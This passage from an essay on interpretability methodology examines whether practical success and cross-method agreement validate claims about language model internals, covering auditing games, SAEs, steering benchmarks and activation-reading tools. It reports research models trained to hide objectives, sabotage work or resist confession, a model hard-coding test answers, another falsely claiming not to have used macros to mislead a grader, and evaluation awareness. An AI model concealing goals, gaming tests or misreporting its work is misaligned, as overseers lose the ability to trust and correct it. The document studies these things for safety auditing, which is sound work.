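An account of a language model can help a researcher find a hidden fault, edit a fact or steer the output even if she cannot rule out every rival account. A pragmatist counts this practical success heavily in the account's favour. We can check how much it should count by using the same methods on networks whose workings or goals we already know.

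### Networks built to a known design

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might compute the fraction of letters so far that are x's. Tracr gives each variable its own directions and each step its own heads or layers, so we can check whether a proposed circuit is right.

These compiled networks look little like trained ones, which pack many features into overlapping directions, so a method could succeed on all of them and fail on every language model. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, the researchers make interchange interventions and adjust the weights until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. They also train the other parts of the network to have no effect on the output.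 The resulting weights look more natural, but the researchers know only that the network matches the algorithm under the kinds of interchange intervention they used.

### Models with a planted goal

Researchers test methods on full-size chatbots by planting a behaviour and asking other people to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

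Four teams then examined the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered that its objective was to get high scores from reward models. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not discover this. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result does not show that access to the internals made the difference.

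Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had an AI agent play it. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The researchers reported that interpretability and the data search were key to winning.

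It is less clear what the SAEs added. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents of Bricken's team succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. In their own run of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an SAE trained on generic data did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

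Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the test to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, made-up citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways to plant it (example conversations, or documents describing the behaviour) with two ways to train the model not to confess. Anthropic reports that the harsher training against confessing brought confession rates below 2%, whereas models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts without any training against confessing.

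An AI agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time by conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using any activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped in only one of the four groups, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse in the two groups with the harsher training.

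SAEs did help with some individual models. The agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed towards AI governance. It succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that used no activations. A tool can also give accurate information and still fail to help. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE's features included relevant ones about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

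The agent can also succeed while making false claims, because it wins if any of its ten final guesses is right, even if the other nine are false. And a correct guess about a model's behaviour does not show that the agent labelled any feature correctly. With Tracr, researchers know the network's mechanism, but with AuditBench they know only what they trained the model to do.

Another game shows that an audit can succeed without any claims about internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor read transcripts that an automated agent had produced and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own report flagged only one saboteur, because the evidence against the others got lost among thousands of transcripts.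 None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the game was easier than Marks's.

### How natural are planted cases?

A model that learned on its own to deceive might be harder to read than any of these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas a naturally learned tendency may be more diffuse. Bricken and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative.

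AuditBench shows how much the method of planting a behavior matters. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. This 29-point gap is larger than the gap between the best tool and plain conversation. Nobody knows which group, if any, resembles a naturally deceptive model. An auditing method that succeeds in all four groups is more trustworthy than one that does very well in a single group, but the four groups still share a base model and a team of designers.

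### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Research on where models store facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" provides one of the clearest cases in which practical success did not show that a claim was true. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for these locations with a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring a layer brought the answer back, that layer seemed to hold the fact. The method pointed to the middle layers, and when Meng's team rewrote weights there, the model said that the tower was in Rome.

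If a fact is stored in a particular layer, as the successful edits seemed to confirm, edits should work better there than at other layers. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing many facts at many layers. They found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well an edit there worked. They could often change a fact by editing a layer that tracing had not picked out, and which layer they edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

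One likely reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Someone can therefore overwrite "Paris" at several points, whether or not the model normally retrieves it there. Edits show that a layer can influence the answer, but not that the model stores the answer there.

### SAEs on practical tasks

Researchers also hoped to validate SAEs by showing that they were useful. If an SAE's entries stand for concepts, a classifier built on those entries should keep working when the wording changes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? (2025)* tested this on eight data sets that differed from the training data, for example because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers built on an SAE's entries often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and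 colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. Plain linear probes worked well on unfamiliar attempts to get round a model's safeguards, while probes built on SAE entries did noticeably worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, a step towards the pragmatic policy it announced that December.

These results are evidence against the broad labels that people give SAE entries. An entry labelled "historical figure" may track something narrower, such as the wording English writers typically use for such people. But the results don't show that the ordinary probes found the model's own concepts, since a probe can also succeed by using whatever correlates with the label.

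Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on a much larger scale. They drew sets of 500 concepts from existing SAE labels for two Gemma-2 models and set two kinds of task. In concept detection, a method has to recognise texts that express a concept, including hard cases where a related word has a different meaning. In steering, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answers. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

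score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 therefore scores 1.5, and one with a zero for any mark scores 0. This lowers the score for a common failure, in which strong steering brings in the concept but ruins the text.

Asking for the concept in the prompt gave the best steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. Prompting involves no claim about the model's internals, so its success at steering is a problem for anyone who ranks such claims by their usefulness.

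Later work defended SAEs by choosing the entries more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering (2025)* distinguished input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which push the model to produce it. Most entries were one or the other, and few were both. At one layer of the larger model, SAEs using output features did best among the methods that work on activations. At another layer, they reached 90.7% of the best method's performance.

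The distinction between decoding and influence explains part of AxBench's result, even if the labels are true. A label based on the texts that activate an entry is a claim about what can be decoded from that entry, whereas steering tests the entry's influence on what the model writes. An entry could reliably detect baseball and still be useless for making a model write about it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the features that seemed able to affect the output and tuned the strength of each one separately. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but did worse than prompting. They argue that successful steering confirms a feature's "ground truth" label. It does confirm that the feature's direction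 can produce the concept, but the model might use a different direction when it writes about that concept without steering.

Failed steering is just as hard to interpret. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the position of an entry's direction among its neighbours in the SAE's dictionary partly predicts how strongly someone has to steer with it to get an effect. The absolute correlation reached about 0.55 in some conditions, although the method worked less well in deep layers. A correctly labelled entry may therefore fail a steering test because it was steered too weakly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the entries most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it.

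*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that comes closer to testing claims about mechanisms. It has two tracks, spanning four tasks and five models. In the first, researchers look for the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the second, they look for the part of an activation that carries a variable from a known algorithm, and test their answer with interchange interventions. On the second track, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than single neurons.

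Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses as a test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)* reports that, in a later competition, methods with non-linear components improved substantially on the same track. Sutter and colleagues showed that non-linear maps can also fit algorithms to random networks, so a higher benchmark score may partly measure the map's flexibility.

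### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods give their results in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle named the word from the model's activations.

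The simplest way to score an oracle is to ask it questions with known answers. Suppose the original prompt mentions the United States and we ask the oracle for the country's currency. If it answers "dollar", it may have read the currency from the activations, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the second possibility on six sets of questions used in earlier research. They compared a describing model that received activations from Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary copy of Llama that read the prompt but received no activations. Both were right 64% of the time. With a different model family, the copy that read the prompt scored 68% and the describing model scored 61%. A high score on these questions therefore can't rule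 out that the describing model was guessing, though these results don't prove that it was.

They then invented people and trained the target model, but not the describing model, on their biographies:

| Facts about the invented people | Describing model's accuracy on their country |
|---|---|
| Fit what the name suggests | 72% |
| Same facts, shuffled between people | 3% |
| Entirely made up, including the names | 0% |

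The describing model did well only when it could guess from the name. In the reverse experiment, it had learned facts that the target had not, and it reported some of them as if they were in the target's activations. These results are strong evidence that the describing model was guessing, at least for the two older methods that Li and colleagues tested. However, the failures may be partly because the activations didn't hold the facts in a form that was easy to extract. On a version of the test with no more than ten possible answers per question, a linear probe found the right one only 18% to 38% of the time.

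*Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* acknowledges that reconstructed text makes oracles hard to evaluate. It recommends better training conversations and activations from several layers. These changes are meant to improve the oracle, but they do not by themselves show where an answer came from.

### Scoring a description by reconstruction

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or answer key. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, one model turns an activation into a short text, and a second model turns that text back into an activation. They train the pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The score is

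FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

FVE (fraction of variance explained) is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models could pass information in a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the text carries most of the information.

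But the score is for the whole text, so it doesn't guarantee that each sentence is true, and many are false. An NLA might describe a passage as mentioning a particular Korean king when the passage only mentions records from his dynasty. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true one hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred at several tokens, were more often true.

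All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors, however, are interested in claims about the model's internal reasoning, which cannot be checked this way.

The researchers used interventions for these. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, it ends with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

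A second experiment gave better evidence. When asked for an odd number and given a hint that even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the result. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while random steering had a smaller effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by promoting the words it contained.

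### Does the model think it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a harder case. The researchers ran the NLA on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test itself. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions.

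If even 1% of the descriptions of ordinary text mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one mistake among their 50 descriptions. Such mistakes must therefore have been rare. But with two alarms in 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so the evaluations that barely exceeded 5% are weak evidence.

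Another possibility is that the describing model, not the target, recognised the test. The describing model begins as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it recognises well-known benchmarks and sometimes names them. It might recover a few phrases from an activation and infer that they come from a test. The researchers think this is less likely with an NLA than with a follow-up question, because the NLA receives only one activation at a time.

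They made three comparisons to support their interpretation. The measure was higher on evaluations than on real use, and it tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The text differs in both comparisons, so a describing model that guessed from the text would give the same results. In the third, they kept the prompt the same and added a direction associated with testing to the activations, and the measure rose. But the NLA might simply have described the direction they added. A more informative test would use target and describing models that know different benchmarks, as Li and colleagues did with invented people.

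NLAs helped in Marks's auditing game, where agents with an NLA could discover the hidden goal without access to the training data. Here too, the describing model began as a copy of the target, so its own weights may have contained information about the invented Oxford study. Where the answer came from need not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden goal, but it does matter for the claim that a particular activation represents that goal. An NLA trained on a later layer also started as a copy of the target, but its descriptions never mentioned reward models, which is some evidence that the activations mattered.

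### The "global workspace"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that needs no describing model. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The tool is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens picks out representations of concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and the paper calls these representations the J-space.

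The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for reporting, reasoning and many other uses. Anthropic says that once "France" appears in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

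We should weigh these findings differently. The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The finding that the model also uses them in several kinds of reasoning is better evidence, because the selection method does not guarantee it. The blocking experiment supports the claim to the extent that blocking other representations of similar size does less harm.

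Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind global workspace theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model and concluded that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences. A model could have a workspace in the functional sense whether or not it has experiences.

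### Evidence from internals in system cards

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their abilities and safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The strength of the checks varied from one finding to the next:

- **Answers in the wrong language.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The team suspected faulty training examples, and later found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated answers.
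- **An ignored tool.** Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, when a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate analysis of how its features influenced the output agreed.
- **A misleading label.** An example from the Mythos Preview system card concerns a model told not to use macros (short stored routines). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that it meant to mislead a grader. As a follow-up, the researchers report the odd-number experiment, which they ran on Opus 4.6.

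The first finding has the best support, because the NLA led the researchers to a fact about the training data that they could check without using the NLA. In the third finding, anyone can see the false line in the code, but the claim about the intention behind it depends much more on the descriptions. An experiment on a different model shows that such reasoning is possible, but doesn't establish that it took place in this case.

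The wording mostly reflects this, since the researchers usually write that the descriptions "suggest" something. Their summary makes a stronger claim, referring to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". In the main text, they accept that the model's beliefs are unobservable and say that the awareness measure can be used to compare conditions but not to determine how confident the model is that it faces a test. A reader who sees only the summary could easily mistake one model's description of another for an established fact.

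### When success supports a claim

As the lie detector example showed, success supports a claim when the claim's rivals would probably have failed. Varied tasks can help, but only if they differ in ways that affect whether the rivals pass. Suppose a true claim has an 80% chance of passing each of three tests and a rival has a 40% chance. If the results are independent, the true claim has a 0.512 probability of passing all three and the rival has a 0.064 probability, so three passes favour the claim by 8 to 1. If the tests instead share a shortcut, so that the rival passes either all three or none, its probability of passing all three rises to 0.4 and the same results favour the claim by only 1.28 to 1. For this reason, AuditBench's four groups are useful in a way that four versions of the same template review would not be.

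A researcher also needs to say in advance what should fail if the claim is true. Early work on editing facts showed that edits succeeded in the layers that tracing had picked out. If the model stores facts in those layers, edits elsewhere should do worse, but when Hase and colleagues tested that prediction, it failed.

The most important comparison is often with a method that ignores the internals. If a prompt steers a model as well as a feature does, or a model that reads only the text answers as well as an activation oracle, then the success of the feature or oracle gives us little reason to believe the claim about the activations. The claim may still be true, but supporting it requires a test that the simpler method would fail.

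For evaluation awareness, the obvious alternative explanation is that the NLA detects talk about tests, whether or not the target model represents its own situation as a test. This fits the two ordinary programming sessions that the NLA flagged, since both were conversations about designing evaluations. Researchers could collect many such conversations, along with tests whose only sign of being tests is one that only the target model has learned to recognise. If the NLA flagged the tests but not the conversations, that would be good evidence that it detects what the target model has recognised.

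## Does agreement between methods show that a claim is true?

Suppose an NLA, a probe and an SAE all indicate that a model has recognised that it was being tested. None is conclusive alone, but coherentists and most realists will count their agreement in the claim's favour. How much it should count depends on whether the methods could fail independently of one another.

### Independent errors

If three methods each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. All three are right in 51.2%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.8/52, or about 1.5%.

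If all the errors instead come from one flaw, such as training labels that mark sarcastic praise as positive, the three methods always agree. In 20% of cases they are all wrong, and the second and third methods add nothing to the first.

Real methods usually fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten language models that acted as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for *n* equally correlated measurements gives this figure:

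*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With ρ fixed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones (1/0.21 ≈ 4.8).

Joshi and colleagues give an example in which repetition doesn't help at all. Two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised. However many people look at the filings and weigh them, they will agree that the two are alike, and only someone with a magnet will find the difference.

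Researchers can estimate how independent two methods are by running both on models with planted ground truth. If each method is wrong on 200 of 1,000 known cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 of the same cases. If both were wrong on 150, the second method would catch only a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

### The same data, different seeds

The simplest check on an SAE is to train it again with a different seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 entries each on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired every entry in one SAE with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoders and once using the decoders.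 They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to something else, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we shouldn't read it as a list of the features the model truly uses.

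Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the random seed. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Leaving the stable features out of the reconstructed activations worsened the model's predictions much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

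Although the individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same subspace, so they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. But features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can describe points in a plane using many different sets of directions. Where this happens, the runs support a claim about the plane, but not that one particular direction in it is a unit of the model's computation. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

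They also ran the test on a null model, a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score well, as they did in Heap and colleagues' experiments. Stability therefore reflects something that training put into the network.

However, all 96 SAEs had the same objective, architecture and data, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias that these introduce. Sharing a seed can also make SAEs agree. Other researchers had matched SAE features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the success in matching features.

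SAEs can also perform similarly without having the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of its features matched the reference's. With 50 million activations, 29% matched.

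### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define these as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They compared eight GPT-2 SAEs, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 entries.

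Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding entries from a larger one. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding such entries tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the dictionary directions of a large one. The second SAE split the entry for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. SAE training encourages such combined entries because it favours having few entries active at once. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six entries, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square".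 A larger SAE can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one.

The two dictionaries give different counts of the features but the same description of the picture. The difference refutes the claim that either dictionary is the unique list of basic units, but not the claim that the network stores colour and shape. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task, and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

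### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers have given up on agreement too early. They propose to report the average similarity of paired features from two runs:

consistency = (1/*n*) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the dictionary directions of the *i*th pair, and the pairs are chosen to make the total as large as possible. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M, consistency reached about 0.80, far above the score of about 0.15 expected for random directions in that model's 768-dimensional space.

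The figure is a best case, because Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. It's also an average across features that varied widely, from a mean similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active to 0.51 for the rarest. This matters for safety because a feature for a rare dangerous behaviour is likely to be among the least consistent.

Agreement is useful as evidence only if it tends to be higher when the claim is true. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. When the SAE had as many entries as there were features, TopK scored about 0.97 for both consistency between runs and similarity to the true features. With 160 entries for 80 features, similarity was 0.95 but consistency was only 0.77, because different runs chose different near-copies of the same feature. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a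 dictionary is inaccurate.

Song and colleagues treat consistency as a practical lower bound on accuracy. This held in their experiments, where features occurred in random combinations, but it needn't hold elsewhere. Suppose "blue" and "square" always occur together with equal strength, and their directions are at right angles. Every run could learn the same merged direction and score a perfect 1 for consistency, even though that direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of the two true directions.

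They also appeal to a theorem that if every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* dictionary directions, and different sums never coincide, then a suitable set of examples fixes the directions up to order and scale. The cited version uses *k* × *C*(*d*, *k*)² examples, where *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the dictionary's *d* directions. That is 940,800 examples for 16 directions with 3 active, and more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 directions with 64 active. The theorem explains how consistency is possible, but no real training run could supply that many examples.

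Song and colleagues want claims about causes or safety to rest on SAE features with measured stability. Some critics say that these features are only a convenient decomposition, so we shouldn't expect them to repeat across training runs. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if it is stable. Others worry that requiring stability would stifle exploration or distract from work on circuits. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, and point out that a circuit is hard to check if its features change with the seed.

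The studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent on Pythia. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that the older ReLU SAEs were more consistent, as did Gerasimov's team. In Gerasimov's comparison, the more consistent SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a researcher who maximised consistency alone could get a worse account of the network.

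### Different kinds of method

Methods that work differently seem more likely to fail independently. They may also disagree because they measure different things. Researchers found this with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six such methods and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

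Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, the input that a method compares the real one to. Suppose a model outputs 2*x* + *y*, and the input is *x* = 3, *y* = 4. With a baseline of (0, 0), *x* contributes 6 and *y* contributes 4. With a baseline of (3, 0), *x* contributes nothing. Both answers are correct, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that disagreement between methods is informative only when they compute the same quantity.

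Researchers can also produce agreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between attribution methods part of a model's training objective. This may make the model easier to explain, but the methods' agreement is then no longer independent evidence that their attributions are correct.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared probes and several types of SAE on concepts they knew in advance. They generated about 382,000 sentences and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The probes tracked the labels best. The SAEs also separated the concepts well, with most entries responding to only one concept, but it generally took about ten entries to capture a concept fully.

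By these measures, the methods all indicated that the models keep sentiment separate from tense, but steering gave a different result. Mueller and colleagues steered with the best SAE entry for each concept and divided its effect on that concept by its total effect on the others. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model, so the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. The earlier scores could not have revealed this because they were all correlational. However, Mueller and colleagues measured the steering effects with probes on the final layer, and a probe may respond to changes that never affect the generated text.

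Causal searches don't simply confirm the other methods either, since distributed alignment search did better than SAE entries on MIB. Probes and causal searches also usually start from the same concept, chosen by a person. If a researcher labels film reviews for sentiment, both methods will look for the direction that best fits her labels, even if the model tracks whether the reviewer recommends the film. SAE training doesn't start from a chosen concept, but people bring in their own concepts when they name the entries. Joshi and colleagues point to topic models, which sort documents into clusters, as an earlier case in which people's labels gave meaning to arbitrary groupings.

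### Different models

Agreement between models might seem more convincing than agreement between two SAEs for one model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAE features from different language models. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of the result, the features span similar spaces across models.

One explanation for the similarity between networks is that they learn the same structure because it helps them predict text. But the networks also process similar text, and a random network preserves some of the structure in its input. Comparing two random networks on the same texts would show how much similarity would exist without training.

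### Language models that label and grade

Shared error is a particular risk when language models interpret features, because one model often writes the descriptions and the same or a similar model grades them. In Leask and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini described the SAE entries and the simpler directions they broke down into. It then matched each set of simpler directions to the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The descriptions contained usable information, but the test could have missed a misunderstanding that affected both sets of descriptions.

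For example, suppose an entry responds to reviews that recommend a film, and the first model labels it "positive sentiment". A second model that makes the same assumption will predict activity on favourable reviews, and it will usually be right because most favourable reviews recommend the film.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain and colleagues found even more strongly correlated errors among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge.

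*DECODE* (2026), a tool for checking feature descriptions, uses agreement among several language models' explanations in place of the missing ground truth. This is a sensible way to find descriptions that need attention, since disagreement shows that something is unclear, but agreement is weaker evidence that a description is right.

Agreement with human experts can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an automated system on six circuits that researchers had already explained, and the system's explanations seemed competitive with theirs. But a language model may have reproduced the published explanations from its training data, or guessed them.

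There is some evidence for automated grading. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared a language-model judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the model in place of a human annotator. This makes errors specific to the model less worrying, but the comparison cannot detect errors that people make too. A simple control is to test how well a grader performs without the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes this control, using a scoring model trained with the explanation left blank. If such a model scores nearly as well as one that reads the explanation, the score is little evidence of the explanation's quality.

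### When disagreement refutes a claim

If two methods answer the same yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree in 30% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. But even if they always agree, both could be wrong every time.

Before concluding that two results conflict, a researcher has to check that they answer the same question. A probe may find sentiment in a layer where steering has no effect. These results are compatible, because the probe tests whether sentiment can be decoded from the layer, while steering tests whether changing the layer's activations influences the output. The researcher should also check whether one account translates into the other, as "blue square" translates into "blue" and "square". If it does, and both accounts predict the same results for every intervention, they differ only in their level of description.

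| Disagreement | Claim it counts against | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds give different dictionaries | This dictionary is the only correct one | This entry detects legal citations |
| A large SAE merges what a small one separates | The merged feature is a basic unit | The activations hold both properties |
| A probe succeeds, but ablating its direction changes nothing | The model needs this direction for its answer | The property can be decoded here |
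| Two circuits predict different outputs for one swap | At least one of the circuits | Whatever both circuits predict |

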